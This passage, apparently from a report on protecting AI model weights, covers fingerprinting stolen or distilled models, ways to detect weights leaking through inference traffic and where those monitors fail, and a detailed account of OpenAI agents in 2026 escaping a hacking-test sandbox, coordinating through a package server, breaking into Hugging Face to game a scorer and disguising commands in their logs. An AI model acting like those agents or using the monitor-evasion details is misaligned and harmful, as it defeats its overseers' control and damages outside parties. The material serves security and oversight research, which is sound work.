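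where R is the average agreement between two answers from the reference, S is the average agreement between two from the suspect, and B is the average agreement between one of each. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal, say 0.08, and the distance is 0.08 + 0.08 − 0.16 = 0. If the suspect's answers agree with each other at a rate of 0.09 but with the reference's at only 0.07, the distance is 0.08 + 0.09 − 0.14 = 0.03.

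Chance alone can produce a small distance between the two sets of answers, so the tester needs to know how large a distance chance could produce. One way to find out is to mix the two sets, split them again at random and recalculate the distance, many times over. This is the same idea as shuffling hidden units in the tests on weights.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With the false positive rate set at 5%, its median detection rate for quantised and watermarked versions was 77.4%. It did much worse when the only change was storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. But it was sensitive to further training, and could tell a Llama model from the original more than half the time after only 42 steps of fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test questions had nothing to do with code.

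They also compared 13 different models, eight with open weights and five from OpenAI. The test distinguished every pair in every trial, except for pairs within the Llama family, where it succeeded about 75% of the time.

They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which a program sends requests), through which nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclosed this connection and said the company did not know of the study before publication.

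A flagged endpoint may still be running the advertised model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was, but quantisation, a watermark or different software settings could all have contributed. The tester has to find the cause of any change the method detects.

These models are now old, but the method is still in use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to offer well-known models. The study combined the equality test with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that turns a model's answers into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from those of known models. The equality test covered eight model configurations at three resellers. One reseller's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions, and the LLMmap results had also suggested a mismatch.

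According to the study, passing the test does not prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the questions the tester sent. A reseller could send mathematics questions to the genuine model and all other questions to a cheaper one.

The test has a more basic drawback for investigating suspected theft, because it was built to find differences. An investigator wants to show that two models are the same, and finding no difference in 250 answers is only weak evidence of that. If a thief quantises or fine-tunes a stolen model, the test will correctly show that the model is no longer identical to the original, but not whether it began as a copy.

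### How users identified the model behind Composer 2

A case from March 2026 shows that much simpler evidence can settle such a question. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a blog post, describes how a developer named Fynn noticed an internal model name in data from the API. The name included the model's origin and how it had been further trained, and Cursor had apparently not thought to change it.

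Yulun Du, who leads the first stage of training at Moonshot, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. He found it identical to Kimi's and concluded that Composer 2 was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model".

An outsider can often make this kind of check through an API, because many services report how many tokens each request used. If two services give the same counts for thousands of odd words and strings, they almost certainly split text in the same way. But a developer can use somebody else's tokenizer for a model it has trained from scratch. The tokenizer and the internal name together made a strong case because they pointed to the same model, and an innocent explanation for one would not have accounted for the other.

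Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, soon confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). He said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. In The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the quarter refers only to pretraining, the first stage. Cursor's share of the total would then be larger, because it also did all the later training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several base models, chose Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and trained it further on code and then on simulated programming tasks.

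Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so Cursor did not have to steal it. Du also asked publicly why Cursor was not respecting the licence, but that is a dispute about the terms of use.

An equality test on the answers would probably have missed the connection between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5, because it would have correctly identified them as different models. If 42 steps of fine-tuning can make a model distinguishable from its earlier version, Cursor's far longer training must have done so too.

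If Anthropic and the US agencies are right, Moonshot trained its Kimi models partly on Claude's answers. Some of Claude's habits could then have passed to Kimi, and from Kimi to Composer 2. An investigator who noticed them in Composer 2 might have suspected Cursor of holding a copy of Claude, even though no weights had left Anthropic.

### Telling a distilled model from a stolen one

Similar answers therefore cannot prove that anybody stole a model's weights. Gao and colleagues found that models from the same family usually gave the most similar answers, even when their sizes differed greatly, and suggested that training data was the reason. A distilled student is trained on the teacher's answers, so its own answers should also become more similar to the teacher's, and more successful distillation will make it look more like a stolen copy.

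If investigators can get the suspect model's weights, they can run the tests described in the Pangu dispute, which classify a copied model as related to the original and a distilled one as independent. Without the weights, a developer has two useful checks.

The first is to look for a relay. The developer sends the suspect service a question that nobody else would ask, then searches its own logs for that question. If it turns up, the service is forwarding requests to the original model, which explains why the answers are similar. If it doesn't, the service may still be using a copy hosted by a cloud company, so the developer has to ask its cloud partners to search their logs too. It also has to allow for a service that forwards only some requests or rewords them.

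The developer can also train its model in advance to answer a secret string, such as 20 random letters, with a particular sentence. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of that length, so a distiller would almost certainly not send the right one by accident, even in 151 million requests. The student model would then have no example of the response to learn from, whereas a stolen copy would still give it.

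| Reason for the similar answers | Test question appears in the developer's or its partners' logs | Model responds to the secret code | Weights match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service forwards requests | Yes | Yes | There is no separate copy to compare |
| Somebody stole the weights | No | Yes, unless later training erased the response | Yes |
| A company distilled the model | No | Almost certainly not | No |
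| The models had similar training data | No | Almost certainly not | No |

The developer has to put the code in the model before the theft, and a thief's further training may remove it, so it proves little if a suspect model doesn't reply with the expected sentence. If it does, that is strong evidence, but only for people who believe the developer chose the code beforehand. Otherwise the company accused of theft could claim the developer searched the suspect model for an odd response and then presented that as the secret. The developer could avoid this by leaving the code and the expected sentence with a neutral party before releasing its own model.

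## Experiments in detecting weights as they leave a server

If a thief keeps stolen weights private, the developer has no suspect model to test, so its best chance of detecting the theft is while the weights are leaving its servers. Researchers have tested ways of doing this on fairly small open-weight models, and Anthropic has described some of the controls it applies to its own models.

### Size and outgoing traffic

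A frontier model is large enough that its developer has time to notice a theft while the weights are being sent. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and the transfer time depends on the connection speed.

| Speed of the connection | Time to send one terabyte | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 99.9% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 91% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | Under 0.01% |

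The last column assumes that the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the intruder on any given day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model, in which each extra day gives the defender another chance. In reality the daily chance would fall over time, because an intruder who has gone unnoticed for a year has probably found a place where nobody is looking. The last figure is therefore too optimistic about detection, but a slow transfer is still riskier for the thief than a fast one. Brown and colleagues warn that compression reduces this risk, because a smaller file takes less time to send.

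Most other secrets are too small for a slow connection to protect. The text that Linwei Ding took from Google, roughly six megabytes, would pass through the slowest connection in the table in eight minutes. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) goes further than slowing the connection. It suggests that, because weights are so large, a developer might cap the total amount of data its inference servers can upload, so that even an attacker in full control of them could not get the weights out.

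Anthropic uses a milder version. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the company's weights, and security systems that can block traffic using an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic called these controls "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an intruder who had broken through most other defences would find it very difficult to remove the weights before somebody noticed. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out which data was leaving its systems and why, which it needs to know to recognise unusual traffic.

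A developer can tightly cap how much data leaves its servers through most channels. *Defending against model weight exfiltration*, a summary of research on the problem, gives engineers' remote logins as an example. The exception is the channel that carries answers to customers. If customers need a terabyte of answers a day, the cap must be at least that high, and an intruder who controlled the inference servers could in principle send out a terabyte of weights a day disguised as answers. The developer therefore has to check the content of the answers as well as their size.

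### Recomputing answers on a trusted server

Filters that look for odd text, such as long strings of numbers, would catch only a careless intruder. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check. An intruder who uses a model's answers to carry stolen weights has to alter those answers, so they no longer match what the model would have written. The developer logs every request and answer, and a separate, trusted server reruns a random sample of the requests through the same model and checks whether the answers match.

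This works only if the trusted server can repeat the random choices that went into an answer. The software picks each token using a sequence of random-looking numbers, which it calculates from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so if the developer logs the seed too, the trusted server can make the same choices.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%. A common way to choose between them is to use a random seed to draw a number between 0 and 1, and pick "yes" if it is below 0.7. If the seed produces 0.35, the answer should be "yes", and a logged "no" would be hard to explain. If the seed produces 0.69999, a tiny change in the calculated probability could turn "yes" into "no", so a mismatch would probably be harmless.

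Such tiny changes are normal, because computers round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would add 0.4 to 100 and round the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. But if it added the two 0.4s together first, it would then add 0.8 to 100 and round 100.8 to 101. Inference servers keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order of their additions can depend on how many other requests they are handling at the time.

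*MarginGate* (2026), a study of how to make models' answers reproducible, varied the number of requests that a server handled together and found that between 0.36% and 0.59% of tokens changed in the small model Llama 3.2 1B. Rinberg and colleagues sent one request to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. They diverged at about 5% of the points on the map, compared with only 0.2% when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on hardware it controlled. A commercial service under heavy load may therefore produce many more harmless mismatches than a laboratory test.

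One changed token also alters everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the earlier ones. The trusted server therefore reads the logged answer instead of generating its own, since a single harmless mismatch could otherwise make the rest look wrong. For each position, it works out which token the seed should have selected after the logged text up to that point. It can do this for all positions at once, which is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the text.

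The check then sorts tokens into three classes. A token is safe if it fits the seed, allowing for rounding. A token that does not fit is suspicious if it is among the model's most likely candidates (roughly the top eight in the main result). Any other token is dangerous. The developer can withhold and regenerate an answer that fails, or log the failures and look for a user or machine that produces too many.

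### How much could still get out

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took 500 requests from a public collection of real conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens. For each position, they counted the tokens that the check would accept, because a server can hide data only where it has a choice of tokens. The total choice across all positions sets an upper limit on how much data any method, known or unknown, could hide.

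For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited leakage to less than 0.5% of what unchecked answers could carry. A service that sends a terabyte a day could then leak at most 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take at least 200 days instead of one. An intruder could still steal the weights through the answers, but the check will flag a fast transfer, and a slow one gives the developer months to find the intruder by other means. Rinberg and colleagues see this as a step from the third towards the fourth of RAND's five security levels.

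The false positive rate is less clear because the paper gives two different figures. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1% of harmless tokens, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower. With 500-token answers, the higher rate would produce an average of five false flags per answer, and the lower rate one for every 20 answers. Even at the lower rate, a service that checked a million answers a day would produce 50,000 false flags daily, too many for a security team to investigate one by one.

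The trusted server doesn't have to check every answer. If an intruder has altered 1% of them, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer. The server must still detect the alteration, and the sample is useless if the intruder can predict which answers the developer will pick.

The upper limit also assumes that the intruder cannot reach the trusted server, that the log records exactly what left the building, and that the intruder cannot choose the random numbers. A real intruder would attack these assumptions. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the trusted server almost disconnected from the network and running a copy of the software from before the break-in. This is feasible because the checks need not run at the speed customers expect.

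Commercial services are also more complicated than the test set-up. Many use a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough. The check would have to do the same, which would leave more room for hidden data. The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, so developers would have to measure the limit again on their own systems.

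### Adding up weak evidence

A patient intruder might alter so little that no single answer looks unusual. The developer could lower the alarm threshold, but would then get more false alarms. A test with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 97% chance of raising at least one within a year.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method that avoids this. The method keeps a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer. An alarm goes off if the score reaches a fixed level, and the chance of an alarm when there is no tampering stays below a known limit, however long the monitoring continues.

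As a simplified example, suppose that 2% of harmless answers contain a certain kind of mismatch, and that tampering would raise this to 4%. The developer doubles the score for each answer that contains a mismatch, because a mismatch is twice as likely with tampering. If an answer contains none, the developer multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, because 96% of answers would have no mismatch with tampering, and 98% would have none without tampering.

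If nobody is tampering, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1

The score therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without ever going into debt. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If it were higher, the game would pay out more than $1 on average and would not be fair. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. So an alarm set at a score of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the developer checks the score after every answer for years.

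If somebody is tampering, mismatches occur in 4% of answers and the score tends to rise. Its natural logarithm grows on average by

0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per answer. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the alarm comes after roughly 870 answers. By then there will have been about 35 mismatches where the developer would have expected 17. Without tampering, the score would typically have dropped to about 0.004 over the same number of answers.

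A busy service could check 870 answers within minutes, but that many is enough to detect tampering only if all of them are affected. If the intruder controls one server in a hundred, the share of mismatched answers across the whole service rises only from 2% to 2.02%, which is almost impossible to notice. The developer should therefore keep a separate score for each server. With 100 scores, the chance that at least one ever raises a false alarm could be as high as 10%, so the developer would need to set a higher alarm level to keep the same overall protection against false alarms.

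### What the method caught

The real method must handle much noisier answers. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, between 41% and 87% of harmless answers contained at least one mismatch, so finding one proved almost nothing. The team therefore also recorded how close the choice between tokens had been. Where two tokens were almost tied, 10% to 40% of harmless tokens mismatched, depending on the model, compared with fewer than 0.1% where the gap was widest. The method averages seven scores, each counting only answers with a mismatch beyond a certain gap.

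The developer also has to estimate the harmless rate from answers it trusts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 answers to choose the gaps and another 125 to estimate the rates, then replaced each estimate with a cautious upper limit. With so few answers, these limits make the method much less sensitive. Even if a kind of mismatch never appeared among the 125, the method would have to allow for it in about 5.6% of harmless answers. The 2% in the example above would require a larger sample.

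The researchers set the alarm at a score of 200, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 0.5%. They allowed another 0.5% for the possibility that the upper limits were still too low, for a total of 1%. They then simulated an intruder who did not know the seeds and one who did. The second could make changes look more like harmless mismatches, and was tested at three rates of leakage.

| Model | Harmless answers with any mismatch | Intruder without the seeds: median answers before the alarm | Intruder with the seeds: share caught within 250 answers, from slowest to fastest leak |
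|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 6 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The method caught the intruder without the seeds every time, usually within 14 answers. Against the intruder with the seeds, it did well on two models and almost completely failed on the other two. Those two are mixtures of experts, which had more harmless mismatches at wide gaps, so the intruder could hide more easily. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that rounding differences sometimes send a token through different blocks of the model, but they say four models are too few to establish this. If the method fails on mixtures of experts generally, that would be a serious weakness, because the design is common among large models.

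The method missed only slow leaks. The fastest one it missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. If a service sends a terabyte of text a day at about four bytes per token, a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years to leave at that rate, even if the intruder altered every answer. A model stolen this way would probably be obsolete before the thief had all of it. A password, however, is short enough to leak quickly even at this rate.

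The method raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated runs of harmless answers on each model. This is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent runs would be, because all the runs for a model reused the same 250 answers in different combinations. The mathematical limit of 1% on the chance of a false alarm is more reassuring, but it holds only while the model, the software and the mix of customers' requests stay as they were when the developer estimated the harmless rates. After a major change, the developer has to estimate the rates again, and each restart adds up to another 1% chance of a false alarm. The estimates must also come from a period without an intruder, because the method would otherwise treat the intruder's altered answers as normal.

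Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the earlier check by Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised a false alarm in at least 98% of the harmless runs and missed every intruder without the seeds. But Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately let developers decide how to combine the results for single tokens, so this mainly shows that one flagged token is a poor reason to sound an alarm. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, contributed to both papers.

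### Administrators, backups and cloud partners

This monitoring covers only the answers that an inference server sends to customers. Rinberg and colleagues list several other routes that it would miss. An administrator with valid credentials can copy a whole checkpoint directly to outside storage. Limits on outgoing traffic might stop that, but they have to allow engineers' legitimate transfers.

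A thief could also take the weights from backups. A developer keeps these on other machines, which may be less well protected than the inference servers because customers don't constantly depend on them. Backups are usually encrypted, so the thief would also need the key. But a key is tiny, so limits that rely on the size of the weights don't protect it. The developer therefore has to guard the systems that store its keys as carefully as those that store the weights.

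A developer's limits also apply only to its own network. If a cloud company hosts a copy of the weights, as Amazon does for the models in Bedrock, that copy would leave through the cloud company's network, and only the cloud company's monitoring could reveal the transfer. Anthropic's report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access. The developer still depends on the partner to apply these controls properly and share what they reveal.

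Finally, recomputing an answer shows only whether the model produced it. If a model wrote out its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, the trusted server would produce the same text and the check would pass.

### Access logs and decoy files

Access logs cover some of these gaps. They record who opened a file, when and from which machine, so they can reveal copying even if the copy never crosses the developer's outer network. But theft is hard to distinguish from ordinary work in these logs, as it was in Ding's case.

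Anthropic tries to make its logs easier to interpret by requiring two people for every access to the weights. An employee has to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires after a limited time. If the log shows that somebody opened the weights without a matching approval, the security team knows to investigate. A thief with a convincing reason could still get approval, and the second person might not see what happened to the file afterwards.

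The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who specifically target the company. It defined sophisticated insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the employees best placed to copy the weights. Some of the controls would still hinder both groups, but Anthropic did not claim to be well protected against either.

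A decoy file avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting logs. The developer creates a file that looks like a valuable checkpoint, stores it where an intruder would search and gives employees no reason to open it. Only an intruder, an employee looking around or a program such as a virus scanner would then open the decoy, and the security team can rule out the programs in advance. Each remaining alert is worth investigating, even if there are only a handful a year.

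The decoy can also be a password or key that protects nothing. The developer gets an alert when somebody tries to use it, which could later expose a thief who found it in a stolen backup, even if nobody noticed the copying at the time. But an administrator who knows where the real weights are has no reason to touch a decoy, so a decoy that nobody has opened is poor evidence that nobody has copied the weights.

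Anthropic's 2025 report says that the company uses honeypots, a general term for decoys of this kind, but understandably doesn't say where they are or how many there are. It also mentions central logs with automatic alerts, and simulated break-ins by outside experts, among more than 100 new controls. It does not say whether any of them has caught a real attempt to take the weights. Alerts are useful only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI missed alerts in 2026 when its agents left their test environment.

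The methods for checking answers came after Anthropic's report, and it is unclear who uses them. Rinberg and colleagues thank Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing their scheme "in real-world settings", but do not name the company whose servers he worked on.

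## OpenAI's escaped agents in 2026: whether the model itself got out

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company had tried to seal off from the internet broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Six days after that intrusion ended, agents gained administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Those rights put them much closer to a developer's weights than the outsiders who used Mythos Preview had been, and make the incident the best-documented case in which a model might have copied itself.

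### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret text that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see everything the models could do. Each agent's commands ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to reach the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package service on OpenAI's own network.

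Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in Artifactory and used flaws in the service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these credentials and other flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

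METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would examine their records and reject any flag obtained improperly. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anybody.

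### Eight weeks of warning signs

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
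| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI discovered the break-in, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
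| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem three times before the attack on Hugging Face. The responders on 27 June even traced the alert to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. Their decision to let the test continue is easier to understand because ExploitGym is a hacking test, where some suspicious activity is expected. Google had a similar difficulty with Linwei Ding, whose access to confidential files looked like part of his job.

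Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outage prompted an internal investigation, which found that the agents had compromised Artifactory. OpenAI removed the credentials the agents had been using, blocked the flaw and reported it to the manufacturer. But the leaders handling the outage did not realise how important the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. They treated the incident as a fault in one service, and agents reached the internet again within a day of the tests resuming.

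On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had therefore noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's own network. The activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the alert led OpenAI to the source of that attack. While investigating the activity, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had found the same account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack from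 the server's address, but nobody can say when.

OpenAI had an explanation 55 days after the first forbidden internet access and nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. It then told the public within a day, whereas it took at least 14 months to disclose the 2023 intrusion into its messaging systems. This time the victim was another company, Hugging Face, which had already announced the attack.

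The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* describes conditions that make such signs easy to miss. OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, on a system that is not monitored by default, and they produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It says that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that the system would detect a different incident, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this one.

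### Acting elsewhere without moving there

An agent can break into another company's computer without the model moving there. OpenAI's inference servers kept running the model while its commands took effect at Hugging Face. The agents installed small programs on Hugging Face's servers, but these only fetched new commands and returned the results, and did not contain the model.

One event during the attack suggests that the agents still depended on OpenAI's servers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks some outside process ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face dropped significantly afterwards. If the coordinators had been running as copies somewhere else, ending their sessions at OpenAI would not have stopped them.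 This doesn't rule out a copy that was stored but never started, or one that didn't use the message board.

News reports can blur the difference by using "escape" for several things. Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026) covers further cases at OpenAI, but one of its sources said none of those agents were thought to have left the company's network. They apparently got out of a sandbox without reaching any outside computer, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face case did act on outside computers. The word "escape" does not mean in either case that the model's weights were moved.

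### What copying itself would require

To exfiltrate itself, a model has to obtain its own weights, send them out, find suitable machines and start running on them. Each step would leave traces, though not always where the developer can see them.

| Step | Likely traces | What OpenAI's agents are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weights and get permission to read them | Entries in the storage system's access logs, use of a decryption key | Gained administrator rights over a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
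| Send them out | Hours or days of heavy outgoing traffic | Gained internet access and moved files, the largest with a published size being 731 megabytes |
| Obtain machines to run them | A new cloud account, a bill, or complaints from a machine's owner | Took over another company's software on the cloud service Modal, and servers at Hugging Face |
| Start the copy and keep it running | Heavy use of specialised chips, repeated connections to other services | Nothing reported |

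The agents had some of the abilities needed to get the model out, since they could find unknown flaws, steal credentials and use other people's machines. But a terabyte of weights is about 1,400 times as large as the 731-megabyte file. That file was also test data they downloaded, not something they sent out of OpenAI. Running a frontier model on a server is much harder than running commands on it, because the model needs a lot of specialised hardware.

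The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested these abilities separately. Its *RepliBench* (2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how to obtain money and computing power, copy weights out, install a copy and keep it running. In 15 of the families, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to nine families. Models could copy weights past simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and to make a copy last. The researchers concluded that none of the five was yet a credible threat.

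Succeeding at least once in ten attempts is a generous measure, because a model with only a 7% chance of success per attempt would pass about 52% of the time. If self-exfiltration had four independent steps, each with a 7% chance of success, about one attempt in 42,000 would get through all of them. A real attempt would also have to avoid notice, and even failed attempts leave traces.

This calculation can be too reassuring when agents share their discoveries, as OpenAI's did. Each agent could start from the furthest point any of them had reached. If 100 agents each have a 7% chance of completing a step, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.9%, and all 100 can then move on to the next step. METR describes agents that knowingly risked failing their own tests to gain information for the group.

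*RepliBench* did not test large groups of agents working together against a frontier developer's defences, and the models it tested are now old. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) cited newer AISI results showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. But those results concern hacking in general, and the replication experiments that other researchers published in 2026 used only public weights.

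### What OpenAI has said about the weights

OpenAI's technical report does not say whether the agents reached, read or copied any model weights. It does say that by 23 July the company had shut down all known work involving the family of research models and locked down their weights, and that on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the Hugging Face attack and of models derived from it. On 28 July OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and withdrawn it from researchers.

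On 29 July, six days after the lockdown, OpenAI found another checkpoint from the same family, which had received little traffic, and shut it down. The checkpoint was apparently still on OpenAI's own systems, so it is not evidence of an escape. But it shows that OpenAI did not have a complete list of the family's running checkpoints when it locked them down. A developer that has lost track of a copy inside its network will find it harder to show that no copies exist outside it.

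OpenAI also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to re-encrypt them with new keys. Changing the keys would make sense if the agents might have seen the old ones, but it is also a normal precaution after any serious break-in. The new keys protect the files that OpenAI still holds, but not a copy that somebody had already taken and decrypted.

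The report's main assurance is that the incident did not affect customer data or the functionality or availability of OpenAI's products. This could be true even if the agents had copied a checkpoint, because the main model involved was not part of any product.

OpenAI's failure to say whether any weights were taken is hard to interpret. It published many embarrassing details, including the alert that its staff had not acted on, and hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its main findings, so it would be strange for it to leave out the theft of a model. But if the logs clearly showed that no weights had left, OpenAI could have said so in one sentence. It may have had no such evidence, or its lawyers may have advised against an absolute claim that later findings could contradict. It may also have thought it obvious that the agents had never come near the weights.

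### What METR was allowed to examine

METR's investigation could not settle whether the model itself got out, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security compromise. The agreement covered seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together between 26 June and 13 July. METR therefore did not examine 19 July, when the agents took over the research cluster and had their widest known access inside OpenAI.

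Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although METR says this did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

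The records had gaps even within the agreed period. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had disguised, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The text was also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though that model had taken part in the attack.

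Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Those limits matter less for METR's findings about the agents' behaviour, which rest on a large amount of evidence. But an investigation with this scope could not have shown that every copy of the weights was still at OpenAI, and METR did not set out to show that.

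### Why a copy probably did not leave

The agents had little use for a copy of their weights. As far as their recorded reasoning shows, they were trying to pass a test, and they had to submit their answers from the sandbox where OpenAI had started them. A copy on another computer could not have submitted those answers.

They also had an easier way to continue their work, which was to pass notes to another agent. The agent that started the main message board was running low on its budget when another agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the new one a file of notes, and the new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Because OpenAI was already running the same weights in many separate sessions, an agent whose session was about to end risked losing its notes but not its weights.

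The agents' route through OpenAI's network may not have led to the weights. A sandbox runs an agent's commands but doesn't need to hold the model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the cluster that the agents took over as one that supported its virtual machines, which suggests that it hosted sandboxes rather than models. The 956 secrets are more worrying, because a password or key can open systems far from where someone finds it. OpenAI has not published a full list of what these secrets opened.

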